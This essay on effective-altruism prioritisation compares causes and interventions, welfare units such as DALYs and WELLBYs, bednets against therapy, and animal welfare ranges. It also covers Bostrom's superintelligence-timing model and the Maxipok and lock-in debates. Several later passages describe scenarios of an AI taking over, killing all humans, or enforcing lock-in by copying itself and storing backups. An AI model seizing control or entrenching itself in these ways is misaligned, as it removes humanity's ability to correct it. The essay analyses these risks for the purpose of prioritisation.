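Michael Plant raises a more basic difficulty with the usual advice to choose a cause first and then look for the best intervention within it. In *How should we prioritise among the world's problems*, a chapter of his doctoral thesis, he asks where the numbers for a whole cause could come from, if not from particular interventions.

He accepts that we can sometimes dismiss a whole cause quickly, when something is true of every possible solution. It may be that none would work, as he suspects of campaigns for gun control in America, that other people will solve the problem whatever we do, or that the problem is too small to matter, like saving a rare species of beetle. Even this screening depends on the objective. Someone who thinks that a species matters in itself would not consider the beetle a trivial problem, as someone who counts only wellbeing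 would.

To rank the remaining causes, analysts have to estimate how much of each problem extra money would solve, and Plant argues that they can do this only by thinking of things the money might pay for. Since they want to do the most good, they should think of the best ones. Plant therefore agrees with the forum reader who said that comparing causes can only mean comparing the best intervention in each. If analysts miss an excellent solution, they will rank the cause too low and then have little reason to look at it again. Plant suspects this is partly why the movement overlooked mental health.

 

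Readers of *Three levels of cause prioritisation* (Leong, 2018) disagreed about whether to compare causes or specific interventions. One thought it nearly always better to compare interventions, because people can evaluate impact per dollar only for interventions, and an unpromising cause may contain an outstanding one. Another replied that if the average intervention in one cause does ten times as much good as the average in another, people should search in the better cause, where an excellent intervention is probably no harder to find. This reply holds only if interventions vary about as much in both causes. If the weaker cause has a few projects a hundred times better than its average, a donor who searches only the better cause will miss them.

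Rethink Priorities' *Doing prioritization better* reaches a similar view. It favours comparing causes when they differ greatly and the interventions within each are similar, or when detailed information about interventions is unavailable. It favours comparing interventions across causes when individual interventions differ enormously. It also warns that people who skip causes altogether might list every neglected tropical disease they can think of and never consider AI.

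The team's estimate that 9 per cent of the movement's prioritisation work compares causes may be too high. That share comes to 19.5 full-time researchers, of whom 15.8 were at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. The team says the institute generally did not compare causes by name, but studied questions that bear on such comparisons. At the ten organisations the team looked at, the equivalent of only about four people compared interventions across causes, which is the work that matters most if Plant's argument is right.

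### Does the objective make any practical difference?

Some people who work on AI risk think the choice of objective matters less than it seems. Nanda (2022), in *Simplify EA Pitches to "Holy Shit, X-Risk"*, argues that introductions to effective altruism should drop most of the moral philosophy. He thinks it is enough to believe that AI has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in our lifetimes, and that biological threats have at least a 0.1 per cent chance. Nanda, an AI safety researcher, gives much more weight to people alive now than to distant generations and doesn't really consider himself a longtermist, but he sees "basically no important implications for my actions". The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar case the same year.

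A 1 per cent chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which is a huge problem whether or not future people count. The donor also needs to know how much her money would reduce the risk. One reader of Nanda's post supposed that $100 billion would lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting seven generations of 8 billion people, he estimated a cost of about $1,780 per life saved, against roughly $4,500 for a good malaria programme. Another reader thought $10 billion would be enough for the same reduction. A third expected the next $10 billion to lower the risk by a full percentage point, and later billions to lower it by far less.

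Applying each guess to living people alone, and then to seven generations, gives these costs per life:

| Cost of lowering extinction risk by 0.1 points | Counting living people | Counting seven generations |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $12,500 | about $1,790 |
| $10 billion | $1,250 | about $180 |
| $1 billion | $125 | about $18 |

At $1 billion or $10 billion, work on extinction beats the malaria programme whether the donor counts only the living or seven generations, so Nanda is right that she can skip the philosophy. At $100 billion, the malaria programme does better if she counts only the living, but work on extinction does better if she counts seven generations. These guesses are very rough, but if the third reader is right that the cheap opportunities will run out, donors who agree today will disagree later even though none of them has changed their mind.

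Claims like Nanda's also warrant caution because of what Gregory Lewis, another writer in the movement, calls suspicious convergence, where someone who supports a project for one reason finds that it is also best by a quite different standard. If two objectives were unrelated, the best of twenty projects by one would have only a 1 in 20 chance of being the best by the other. Often the person has not looked for alternatives when applying the second standard.

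We should expect more agreement between moral views about extinction than about most problems, because it would kill people alive today as well as prevent future lives. Yet Nanda was already working full-time on AI safety when he concluded that his moral views made no difference to what he should do. Readers pointed out that he had shown AI risk to be important, but not more important than factory farming, for example. Nanda accepted that someone who prioritizes farmed animals and doesn't care about the distant future has a reasonable objection. He also guessed that, for a longtermist, work on major disasters in general might be 3 to 30 times less efficient than work aimed strictly at existential risk. At the upper end of that range, the choice of objective makes a large practical difference, even if both kinds of work are called AI safety or biosecurity.

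### The case from ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley make a more careful case that people can support this work without longtermism in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2024). They apply the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and combine published estimates to put the risk of one from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 1.85 per cent over the next decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in that decade is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

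Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year programme that includes better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, the programme would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the Department of Transportation's lowest figure, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounted at 7 per cent a year for ten years, it falls to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 per cent of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive.

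The 0.1-point estimate is the weakest number. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking the reader to imagine a huge set of worlds that match our evidence about this one. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This is a judgement, and a lower estimate could reverse the result. At 0.06 points, the benefit would be about $388 billion and the programme would narrowly fail the cost-benefit test. They think 0.5 points is more realistic, which would put the benefit at more than five times the cost.

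Even if Shulman and Thornley are right, a programme worth funding for the US government need not be the best choice for a donor. On their cautious figures, the government would pay about $2.2 million for each American life saved, well below the $7 million at which an agency might value a life. A donor who counts every living person equally would count 5 million lives saved, at $80,000 each. If the programme reduced the risk by 0.5 percentage points, each life would cost $16,000, still more than the malaria programme's $4,500. Malaria programmes could hardly spend the full $400 billion at that price, and the best parts of Shulman and Thornley's programme would save lives for less than its average cost. But a donor would have to assess those parts separately before choosing them over bednets.

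### Agreeing on a cause but not on a budget

Suppose two funders both rank extinction risk above malaria, but the first counts only the 8 billion people alive today and the second counts a trillion future people. Both can save a life from malaria for $5,000, the price in project Y. By the first funder's count, lowering extinction risk by one in 100 million saves 80 lives, so it is worth up to $400,000 to her. By the second funder's count, it saves 10,000 lives and is worth up to $50 million. While such reductions cost $100,000 each, the two will recommend the same grants and may think they have the same objective. Once the price passes $400,000, the first funder will move her money to malaria, but the second will keep funding extinction risk reduction until the price reaches $50 million.

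Shulman and Thornley think governments should not follow the second funder. A policy that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss could justify paying researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, and cutting pensions, medical care and parks to pay for small reductions in risk. Voters would reject it. They argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis could pass and would lower existential risk by almost as much. If so, the two funders disagree mostly about the last and most expensive reductions in risk.

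The funders would also choose different interventions. A sealed underground refuge, whose residents train to rebuild civilisation after a disaster, can save only the few people inside it. It has little value for a funder who counts only people alive today, but it might be among the best projects for one who counts a trillion future people. Shulman and Thornley think governments should build refuges only to the extent that present citizens are willing to pay for them, and they encourage longtermists to persuade people to pay more. A private donor doesn't need to persuade voters, but if the government has already paid for the vaccines, she may still have to choose between a refuge and bednets, and that choice depends on whose lives she counts.

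## Whose welfare counts, and in what unit

The donor has so far compared projects by the number of lives they save. She can't do that when one grant keeps a child alive and another relieves a woman's depression, because the second saves no lives. The donor needs a unit that measures both benefits, and any such unit involves a judgement about how much a year of life is worth compared with other benefits.

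### Three units

The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) measures lost health, so a health project does good by averting DALYs. Analysts add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, weighting each year of illness by its severity. A death ten years early counts as 10 DALYs, and ten years with a condition a fifth as bad as death count as 2.

Cash can help a poor family in ways that have little to do with health. Economists often measure such benefits on a logarithmic income scale, where a 1 per cent rise in income is worth the same to everybody. A dollar then does 100 times as much good for someone who is 100 times poorer. Raising 100 people's incomes by 1 per cent for a year adds one unit on this scale.

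The wellbeing-adjusted life year (WELLBY) is based on surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives, from 0 to 10. One WELLBY is a one-point increase for one person for one year. The unit can measure the effects of events as different as recovery from depression, a roof repair and a bereavement. But analysts who use it have to assume that a step from 3 to 4 matters as much as a step from 7 to 8, and that a farmer in Uganda and a lawyer in London use the scale the same way.

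### What a healthy year is worth in income

Coefficient Giving measured its health and poverty grants against the good done by giving one dollar to a person who earns $50,000 a year. At that income, a 1 per cent rise costs $500, so doing this for 100 people costs $50,000, and one logarithmic unit of income is therefore worth $50,000. The value of a grant is then:

> value = $50,000 × (logarithmic units of income gained) + V × (DALYs averted)

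V is the dollar value assigned to a year of healthy life. Coefficient Giving raised it from $50,000 to $100,000 in 2021. A grant's multiple is its value divided by its cost, and Coefficient Giving sought grants with a multiple of roughly 1,000. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to very poor families, has a multiple of about 100 because its recipients' incomes are about one-hundredth of the $50,000 benchmark income.

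The table shows four grants of $100,000. The second and third are invented.

| Grant | What it achieves | Multiple at the old rate | Multiple at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash through GiveDirectly | 200 units of income | 100 | 100 |
| Job training | 1,500 units of income | 750 | 750 |
| Treating a painful disease | 1,000 DALYs averted | 500 | 1,000 |
| Vitamin A for children in Kenya | 14 deaths averted, 500 units of income | 747 | 977 |

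The new rate moves the disease project ahead of job training, although neither project has changed. It also raises the vitamin programme from about seven and a half times as good as cash to nearly ten times. The programme gains less than the disease project partly because some of its benefit is higher income. Coefficient Giving also began counting a young child's death as about 51 DALYs instead of 68, to match GiveWell's practice. So although the price of a DALY doubled, preventing such a death became only one and a half times as valuable.

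The evidence for the new rate is suggestive at best. In a 2019 survey that GiveWell commissioned in rural Kenya and Ghana, people valued an extra year of life at between 2.1 and 3.8 years of income. Estimates from other studies in poorer countries range from about 0.6 years of income in rural Bangladesh to 7 in China. GiveWell's weights implied 1.6 years of income for an adult who would otherwise die of malaria. Coefficient Giving chose 2 years and acknowledged that any particular choice seemed fairly arbitrary.

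Its original figure of $50,000 is more awkward. That figure was chosen partly because it made the best health charities come out about ten times as good as cash, which was GiveWell's view at the time, so it can't count as independent support for that ranking.

### Bednets or therapy

A donor who switches to WELLBYs doesn't have to decide how much income health is worth, but she still has to decide how bad it is to die. Plant, McGuire and Dupret show how much depends on this decision in *The Elephant in the Bednet* (2022), a report for the Happier Lives Institute, which evaluates charities by their effect on how people feel about their lives. They compare GiveDirectly, which gives people cash, with StrongMinds, which treats depression with group therapy, and the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. They estimate that $1,000 produces 8 WELLBYs when given as cash and 77 when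 spent on therapy. Bednets are harder to assess because most of their value comes from preventing deaths.

For a death prevented, the simplest calculation is:

> WELLBYs gained = (life satisfaction − neutral point) × extra years of life

The neutral point is the level of satisfaction at which living is neither good nor bad for the person. Plant and colleagues assume that the average person who dies of malaria is 20 and would otherwise live to 70 with a satisfaction of 4.95. With a neutral point of 0, preventing the death gains 247 WELLBYs. At $3,000 per death prevented, that is 83 WELLBYs per $1,000. Sparing the family grief and raising later incomes adds about 7 more. The total of 90 puts bednets ahead of therapy.

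Nobody knows where the neutral point is. If it is 0, no life can be bad, even one of constant torture. If it is 5, life is bad for the average person in Rwanda, whose satisfaction is around 3. Survey estimates are 0.56 in Ghana and Kenya, about 2 in Britain, and 2.5 in preliminary work in the United States, Brazil and China, but the first two surveys included only 70 and 75 people.

Asking outsiders which lives are worth living is no safer. Researchers set the weights for the quality-adjusted life year, a measure similar to the DALY, by asking the public to imagine various illnesses, and some states are rated worse than death. In a study of elderly Swedes, 1.8 per cent were in such a state according to these weights, but 45 per cent of those people called themselves happy or fairly happy.

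The calculation above also assumes deprivationism, the view that death is bad because it takes away the good years a person would have had. On this view, it is usually best to save the youngest, who have the most years to lose. The view also awkwardly implies that death suddenly becomes very bad at a particular moment, whether at birth or at some other point.

The time-relative interest account avoids the sudden jump by making the badness of death also depend on how closely the person is connected to their future self, through memories, plans and character. A baby has little such connection and so a weaker interest in surviving. How much weaker depends on when the connection becomes complete. Saving a five-year-old with 65 years to live is worth 65 good years if the connection is complete at age 5, 21 if at 15, and 12 if at 25. But the account suggests an ugly conclusion of its own, that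 a pregnant woman does little wrong if she takes a drug that will cause severe birth defects, because the foetus has hardly any interest in its future.

Epicureans hold that death isn't bad for the person who dies, since that person no longer exists. They can still count the family's grief and the income that healthier children later earn. Few people fully accept this view, though some may think the quality of a life matters more than its length.

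The next table gives the resulting figures for bednets. Those for neutral points of 1, 2 and 3 follow from the formula. The last column uses the Happier Lives Institute's later, lower estimate for therapy.

| View of death | Neutral point | WELLBYs from $1,000 of bednets | Better buy if therapy gives 77 | Better buy if therapy gives 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprivationism | 0 | 90 | Bednets | Bednets |
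| Deprivationism | 1 | about 73 | Therapy | Bednets |
| Deprivationism | 2 | about 56 | Therapy | Bednets |
| Deprivationism | 3 | about 39 | Therapy | Therapy, narrowly |
| Deprivationism | 5 | about 6 | Therapy | Therapy |
| Time-relative interests | 0 to 5 | about 6 to 70 | Therapy | Depends on the details |
| Epicureanism | Any | about 7 | Therapy | Therapy |

With therapy at 77, only a deprivationist's ranking reverses, at a neutral point of about 0.7. She should choose bednets if she trusts the survey in Ghana and Kenya, and therapy if she trusts the British one.

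GiveWell disagreed, mainly about the therapy. Alex Cohen, a senior researcher there, accepted WELLBYs for the sake of the comparison, along with deprivationism and a neutral point of 0.5. He estimated that $1,000 buys 17 WELLBYs through StrongMinds and 70 through bednets. That makes therapy about a quarter as cost-effective as bednets, though he thought the figure could be anywhere from 5 to 80 per cent.

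Cohen lowered the estimate for therapy because programmes usually work less well outside trials, participants may tell interviewers what they want to hear, journals favour positive results, and the benefits of a few weeks of therapy may fade. He also doubted that relief from depression raises life satisfaction as much as the Happier Lives Institute had assumed. Together, his discounts leave about 29 per cent of the original effect. As he says, the discounts are guesses, and multiplying six of them can greatly reduce an estimate.

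His criticism of the estimated benefits to other household members is better grounded. The institute had assumed that each member gained 53 per cent as much as the woman in therapy, which multiplied the total benefit by 3.6. The evidence was three studies of families where a child had been ill or in a car accident, and in one study the parents' depression had got worse. After correcting for this, the institute lowered the figure to 38 per cent. Cohen's best guess was 15 per cent.

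He also checked the estimates against his moral intuitions. The estimates implied that a donor should offer therapy to 20 people rather than prevent a child's death, which seemed wrong to him. A deprivationist has reason to share that reaction, but an Epicurean would not find the result odd.

The Happier Lives Institute now estimates that StrongMinds produces 40 WELLBYs per $1,000 and that Friendship Bench, another therapy charity, produces 49. The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, dates the StrongMinds estimate to November 2024. Therapy no longer leads the institute's list, and the highest estimate in its *How we vet charities* is 105, for Pure Earth, which works to reduce lead poisoning. Cohen had concluded that therapy fell short of GiveWell's other options even on optimistic assumptions, though he expected two forthcoming trials of StrongMinds to improve the evidence.

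With therapy at 40 and the cost of preventing a death still at $3,000, a deprivationist should prefer bednets at any neutral point below about 2.9, which includes all three survey results. At $4,500, that threshold would fall below 2, and a deprivationist who used the British survey result should again prefer therapy. With Cohen's figure of 17 and a cost of $3,000, the threshold is about 4.3, so a deprivationist hardly needs to settle where the neutral point lies. An Epicurean should choose therapy on any of these estimates.

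### How much a hen counts

Hens can't report how satisfied they are with their lives, so a Rethink Priorities project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer tried instead to estimate animals' welfare ranges, and published its estimates in 2023. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst states it can experience, as a fraction of the human range. An animal with a range of 0.5 gains half as much as a person when each goes from its worst possible state to its best.

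The researchers simplified the problem by assuming that welfare consists only of feelings such as pleasure and pain. They reviewed the evidence on about 90 traits in 11 kinds of farmed animal, including whether the animal behaves as if anxious and whether it will give something up to avoid pain. They then used several models to turn the traits into a range, combined the results, and reduced them to allow for the chance that the animal feels nothing. The middle estimate was 0.52 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens and 0.03 for shrimp. These estimates are very uncertain, and for chickens the plausible range ran from 0.002 to 0.87.

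Suppose a campaign costing $1,000 gets 1,000 hens out of cages for a year and improves each hen's life by 5 per cent of her welfare range (these figures are invented). If the ten points of the life satisfaction scale cover the full human range, a 5 per cent improvement for a human is half a point. If a hen's range is 0.33 times a human's, the campaign produces about 165 WELLBYs, compared with 90 for bednets. At the lowest plausible range for hens, the campaign produces only 1 WELLBY. Bednets come out ahead if the hen's range is below 0.18, a value well inside the interval that Rethink Priorities gave.

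The main objection is that traits show what an animal can do, and it isn't clear why they should also indicate how strongly it feels. A hen with half of the traits doesn't necessarily feel pain half as intensely as a person. Some people would compare neuron counts instead. A chicken has about 220 million neurons and a human 86 billion, which would make the range less than 0.003 and the campaign almost worthless. Rethink Priorities replied that there is little evidence that more neurons mean stronger feelings. That seems right, but it leaves both methods with little support, so the estimate of 0.33 is best treated as a rough placeholder.

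A donor who refuses to choose a number and leaves hens out of the calculation has still given them a welfare range of zero. Coefficient Giving divides its money between different moral outlooks and looks for the best grants under each, rather than putting animals into its formula for health and income.

### Living people and possible people

The bednet comparison counted the years a rescued child would live but gave no value to any children she might later have. This is correct on a person-affecting view, which holds that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for particular people, usually those who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On the total view, we add up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, so creating an extra happy person makes the world better. Ruth used a person-affecting objective, and Omar used the total view.

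Both views have implications that most people dislike. On the total view, an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one that is flourishing. Person-affecting views have trouble accounting for harm in the distant future. On a strict version, burying nuclear waste carelessly makes nobody worse off, even if it poisons people in 300 years. Our policy will affect who meets whom and which children are born, so those people would never have existed under a safer one.

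Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out what a person-affecting view implies about superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than people. His earlier work argued for putting the survival of future generations first. Here he compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases that kill them, or it might kill everyone.

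In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence goes well, medicine lowers everyone's yearly death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, leaving them about 1,400 more years of life on average. If it goes badly, with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately, rather than never, raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, so any risk below 97 per cent is worth taking. If success would add only 20 years to the original 40, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

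He then lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. The expected number of remaining years if we launch after t years is:

> E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate now, 1 in 40, and m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. The risk of disaster starts at p₀ and falls at a rate r. The first term is the years people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times 1,400. Waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of delay. The best moment comes when a further year would cost as much as it gains:

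> t* = (1/r) × ln( p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) )

If this gives a negative number, the best choice under the model is to launch at once. Some of Bostrom's results are below, first with all years counted equally and then with future years discounted at 3 per cent a year.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At once / at once | At once / 29 years | 14 years / 76 years |
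| 10% | 8 months / 2.6 years | 9.4 years / 11.3 years | 13.8 years / 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years / 2.6 years | 3.9 years / 3.9 years | 4.6 years / 4.6 years |

A long wait before launch makes sense when the risk is high and falls slowly. Discounting matters because most of the benefit is years of life in the distant future. In the simple choice between launching now and never launching, a 3 per cent discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent. But if life after the launch would be much better as well as longer, discounting can favour an earlier date, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

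In a more detailed version, Bostrom separates the time it takes to build the technology from any pause before people use it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built, when researchers can test it directly. In the model, the best plan is then often to develop the technology quickly and pause for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that old, sick and poor people generally have reason to want an earlier launch than young and comfortable ones, and that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. He doesn't think the models justify any particular policy on their own.

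Counting future people changes the answer greatly. If humanity's survival is nearly all that matters, the deaths of individuals during a delay in launching AGI hardly affect the total, and the main risk of waiting is that something else might wipe us out first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) takes this approach. The best time to launch is when another year of safety work would raise our chance of survival by no more than that year's other dangers would lower it.

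Suppose the launch risk is 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending humanity each year. The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and the second and third rows below extend Bostrom's model to cases he doesn't calculate.

| What counts | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Only people alive today | 8 months | 19% |
| People alive today, plus all future people with the same total weight | about 7 years | about 10% |
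| Almost entirely humanity's survival | about 29 years | 0.9% |

The second row gives future people very little weight, since all of them together count only as much as the 1,400 years that each living person could gain. Even so, the delay is about ten times as long. If the other dangers were 0.5 per cent a year, the delay in the third row would fall to 14 years and the accepted risk would rise to 4.5 per cent, so counting future people does not always require waiting for near-perfect safety. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a reasonable gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish decision-makers would accept more. Better safety techniques might then lead them to launch sooner, without reducing the overall risk.

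Bostrom's paper angered some readers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads it as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. Another critic, in an online exchange with Bostrom, argued that the paper's person-affecting premise determines its conclusions and that Bostrom did not assess how plausible the premise is. Most people may care less about future generations than about themselves, the critic argued, but they would still care if humanity went extinct after everyone now alive had lived a good life.

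Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complicated view, and that he doesn't endorse it as the whole truth. He thinks studying the parts separately is useful. His subtitle, *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, states the restriction to existing people. But the critic is right that the short delays depend heavily on this restriction, as the table shows.

They also depend on other choices about welfare. Bostrom values a life by its expected length, as a deprivationist would, so his simple model treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the rest living for 1,400 years. Few people would accept the second outcome for everyone else. He also considers the view that life beyond about 70 adds little value, which he admits would make the best delay significantly longer. He rejects this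 view because he thinks people tire of life in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

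## Preventing existential catastrophe or improving the futures that follow survival

For a donor who counts future people, as Omar does, nearly everything she cares about is in the future. She can make it more likely that humanity has a long future, or she can make that future better if it comes. Many longtermists treat the first aim as the only one, a view Bostrom stated most clearly.

### Bostrom's rule and his reason for it

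Bostrom's Maxipok rule is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe need not kill everyone. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) mentions a totalitarian regime that nobody ever escapes, and an AI that takes over and conserves humans much as people conserve giant pandas. In both cases humanity survives but permanently loses most of what it could have achieved.

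*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) sets out the arithmetic that Bostrom published in 2013. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a hundred years, there will be ten million billion future lives, the figure Omar used. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point would then save a hundred million lives in expectation. Bostrom had already written that minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for a utilitarian who adds up welfare and is neutral about risk.

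By this arithmetic, a tiny improvement in the quality of the future is worth as much as a tiny increase in the chance of survival, and both are worth a great deal. If a donor could make each of those lives better by one part in a hundred million, she would add as much welfare as a hundred million whole lives contain. Defending maxipok therefore requires a further reason to think that people can't make such improvements, or that the improvements are always small compared with the value of survival.

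### Survival and quality in one formula

MacAskill and Assadi compare any action x with a baseline b, in which the person wastes the time or money she controls. P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. If a catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value of the future is P × K, and the difference the action makes is:

> change in expected value = (P_x − P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x − K_b)

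The first term, existential impact, is the value of making survival more likely. The second, trajectory impact, is the value of making the future better given that we survive.

The main example is a world where small terrorist groups could build weapons that kill everyone. If governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction this century falls from 1 per cent to 0. But the new government would permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and tighten its control over citizens, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all later times. With K_b set to 1, the existential impact is 0.01 × 1 and the trajectory impact is 1 × (−0.05). The total is −0.04, so forming the government makes things worse. Under Maxipok, governments should still form it, because the rule counts only the existential impact.

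Both percentages are invented, so the next table varies them and shows the change in expected value from forming the government, assuming there are no other risks.

| Extinction risk removed | Future 0.1% less valuable | Future 5% less valuable | Future 50% less valuable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.009 | −0.04 | −0.49 |
| 5% | +0.049 | 0 | −0.45 |
| 20% | +0.199 | +0.15 | −0.30 |

If none of these losses counts as a catastrophe, Maxipok recommends the government in all nine cases and is wrong in four. A defender could reply that halving the value of the future is itself a catastrophe, so Maxipok would recommend against the government throughout the last column. That is a fair reading of Bostrom's definition, which includes any "drastic" loss of potential. But he doesn't say how large a loss has to be to count as drastic.

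Suppose a campaign cuts ten percentage points from the chance of a regime under which the future would be worth a tenth of what it could be. If the future's full potential value is 1, the campaign adds 0.09 in expectation. That gain counts as reducing existential risk if we call the regime a catastrophe, and as improving the future if we don't. The donor has no reason to care which label we use, because her objective is the expected value of the future. The probability of an OK outcome is a simpler proxy for that value.

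### Is the future all or nothing?

That simpler quantity would be a very good substitute if every likely future were either excellent or nearly worthless. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios fall into two such groups. A strong version of this idea, which MacAskill and Assadi call Dichotomy, holds that nearly all the probability lies in two clusters, one near zero value and one at some very high value, and that nothing we do can move the outcome outside them. If the differences within each cluster are also small, the only way to do much good is to move probability from the bad cluster to the good one.

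One argument for Dichotomy is that decent civilisations converge on the best path. Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good societies would do so over time. In one version of this argument, people soon run out of selfish uses for money, so someone with a galaxy's worth of resources and even a weak wish to do good might spend nearly all of it on doing good.

MacAskill and Assadi give examples of how people could fail to converge on what is morally best. An immortal dictator might learn what is best and not care, or he might avoid moral arguments so that they can't change his mind. Great wealth wouldn't necessarily help, because some selfish desires have no limit. For example, if many people each want to be the richest person alive, they can absorb any amount of resources. Others may sincerely want to do good but be wrong about what it is, and fill space with temples to their god. These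 examples show that convergence isn't guaranteed, but they don't show how likely it is.

Another argument is that value has an upper limit. If a hundred billion very happy people lived in freedom and peace on a restored Earth, most of us would not accept a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better. This suggests that such a world already has a good share of all possible value. If so, most futures in which humanity survives might come close to the limit.

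This supports Dichotomy only if the ceiling is low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that we aren't near it already. A worse difficulty is that suffering doesn't seem to have a matching floor. A hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. There are roughly ten billion trillion star systems within reach, so the worst future could be that many times as bad as the best future is good. Even a tiny chance of it would then make humanity's survival bad in expectation, and someone who held this view might have reason to promote extinction, which is the opposite of Maxipok.

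The third argument is that the best use of resources is far better than almost any other. If some arrangement of matter produces a thousand times as much value per unit of energy as the things people are likely to make, then any other future is close to worthless compared with one that fills space with it. The evidence is thin. In one survey, more than half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as the next. But people's perception of light, sound and weight rises only with the logarithm of the stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure may do the same. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic, which seems right, since nobody has much idea what minds very different from ours could feel.

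They also offer two arguments against Dichotomy in general. The first is that different groups may divide up the future. If one group controls 30 per cent of the reachable stars and uses them in the best way, while the others produce little of value, the future achieves about 30 per cent of its potential. That share could as easily be 10 or 60 per cent. An action that slightly increased the share going to people with better values would then improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

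One reader thought that division could have the opposite effect. If a million groups each got a small territory, their differences would average out and most surviving futures would be about equally good, so reaching that division would matter most. This argument depends on the groups developing independently, so it fails if an early decision, such as whether digital minds have legal rights, affects all of them.

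The second general argument is that we don't know which of these theories is true. Someone who gives some weight to an all-or-nothing view and some to a view on which value varies smoothly should expect a mixture, with a fair amount of probability in the middle. The mixture could still be close to all-or-nothing if much more is at stake when the all-or-nothing view is true, because that view would then dominate the average. MacAskill and Assadi object that this way of averaging gives ever more influence to more extreme theories. If a theory gets extra influence because the best things are a thousand times better than the rest on that theory, one on which they are ten billion times better gets far more, and eventually the total has no finite value. That is a good reason to distrust the method, but it doesn't show how much is at stake on each view.

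### Whether anything short of catastrophe lasts

A defender of Maxipok can give up Dichotomy and argue instead that only catastrophes have permanent effects. Dictatorships fall, laws change and cultures drift, so anything else we do now may make no difference in a million years. In the world-government case, if the regime fell after a thousand years of a billion-year future, and every year were equally valuable, the loss would be about one twenty-millionth of the future's value instead of 5 per cent. Removing a 1 per cent risk of extinction would then easily justify that loss.

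MacAskill and Assadi first point out that this argument supports a different rule from Maxipok. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, we should maximise the chance that some civilisation descended from ours survives. That rule gives no reason to work on AI alignment, because an AI that killed every human could still build a civilisation of its own. Few people who follow Maxipok would welcome that conclusion.

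Their second reply is that this century may bring lock-in, meaning that civilisation enters a state it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. An artificial general intelligence (AGI) could enforce a constitution indefinitely, since digital agents can copy themselves exactly, store backups in many places and check that their goals haven't changed. Space settlement could have a similar effect because stars are so far apart that whoever holds a star system may be able to defend it against much stronger attackers. The first division of space could therefore be permanent.

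Short-lived events could matter through the same mechanisms. A dictator who can hold power for only ten years might use that time to find a way to stay in power for another twenty, and AGI might arrive during those twenty years.

People can try to postpone lock-in, for example by adding clauses to major treaties that require later governments to renew them, or by arguing for a temporary ban on claiming resources in space. They can also try to improve what gets locked in, for instance by preventing any one country or company from dominating the institutions that govern AGI.

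In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, an online debate hosted by Tremlett (2025), MacAskill and the philosopher Andreas Mogensen discussed how likely lock-in is. Mogensen worried that the effects of attempts to change values and institutions would fade without a lock-in event, whereas extinction is certainly permanent. MacAskill thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's first reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much. Neither gave a calculation, so a donor has to rely on her own judgement. Another reader of MacAskill and Assadi's argument doubted that even an AGI with fixed goals would remain stable, because new evidence and experience could change how it understood the concepts used to express its goals.

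### A rule of thumb or a principle

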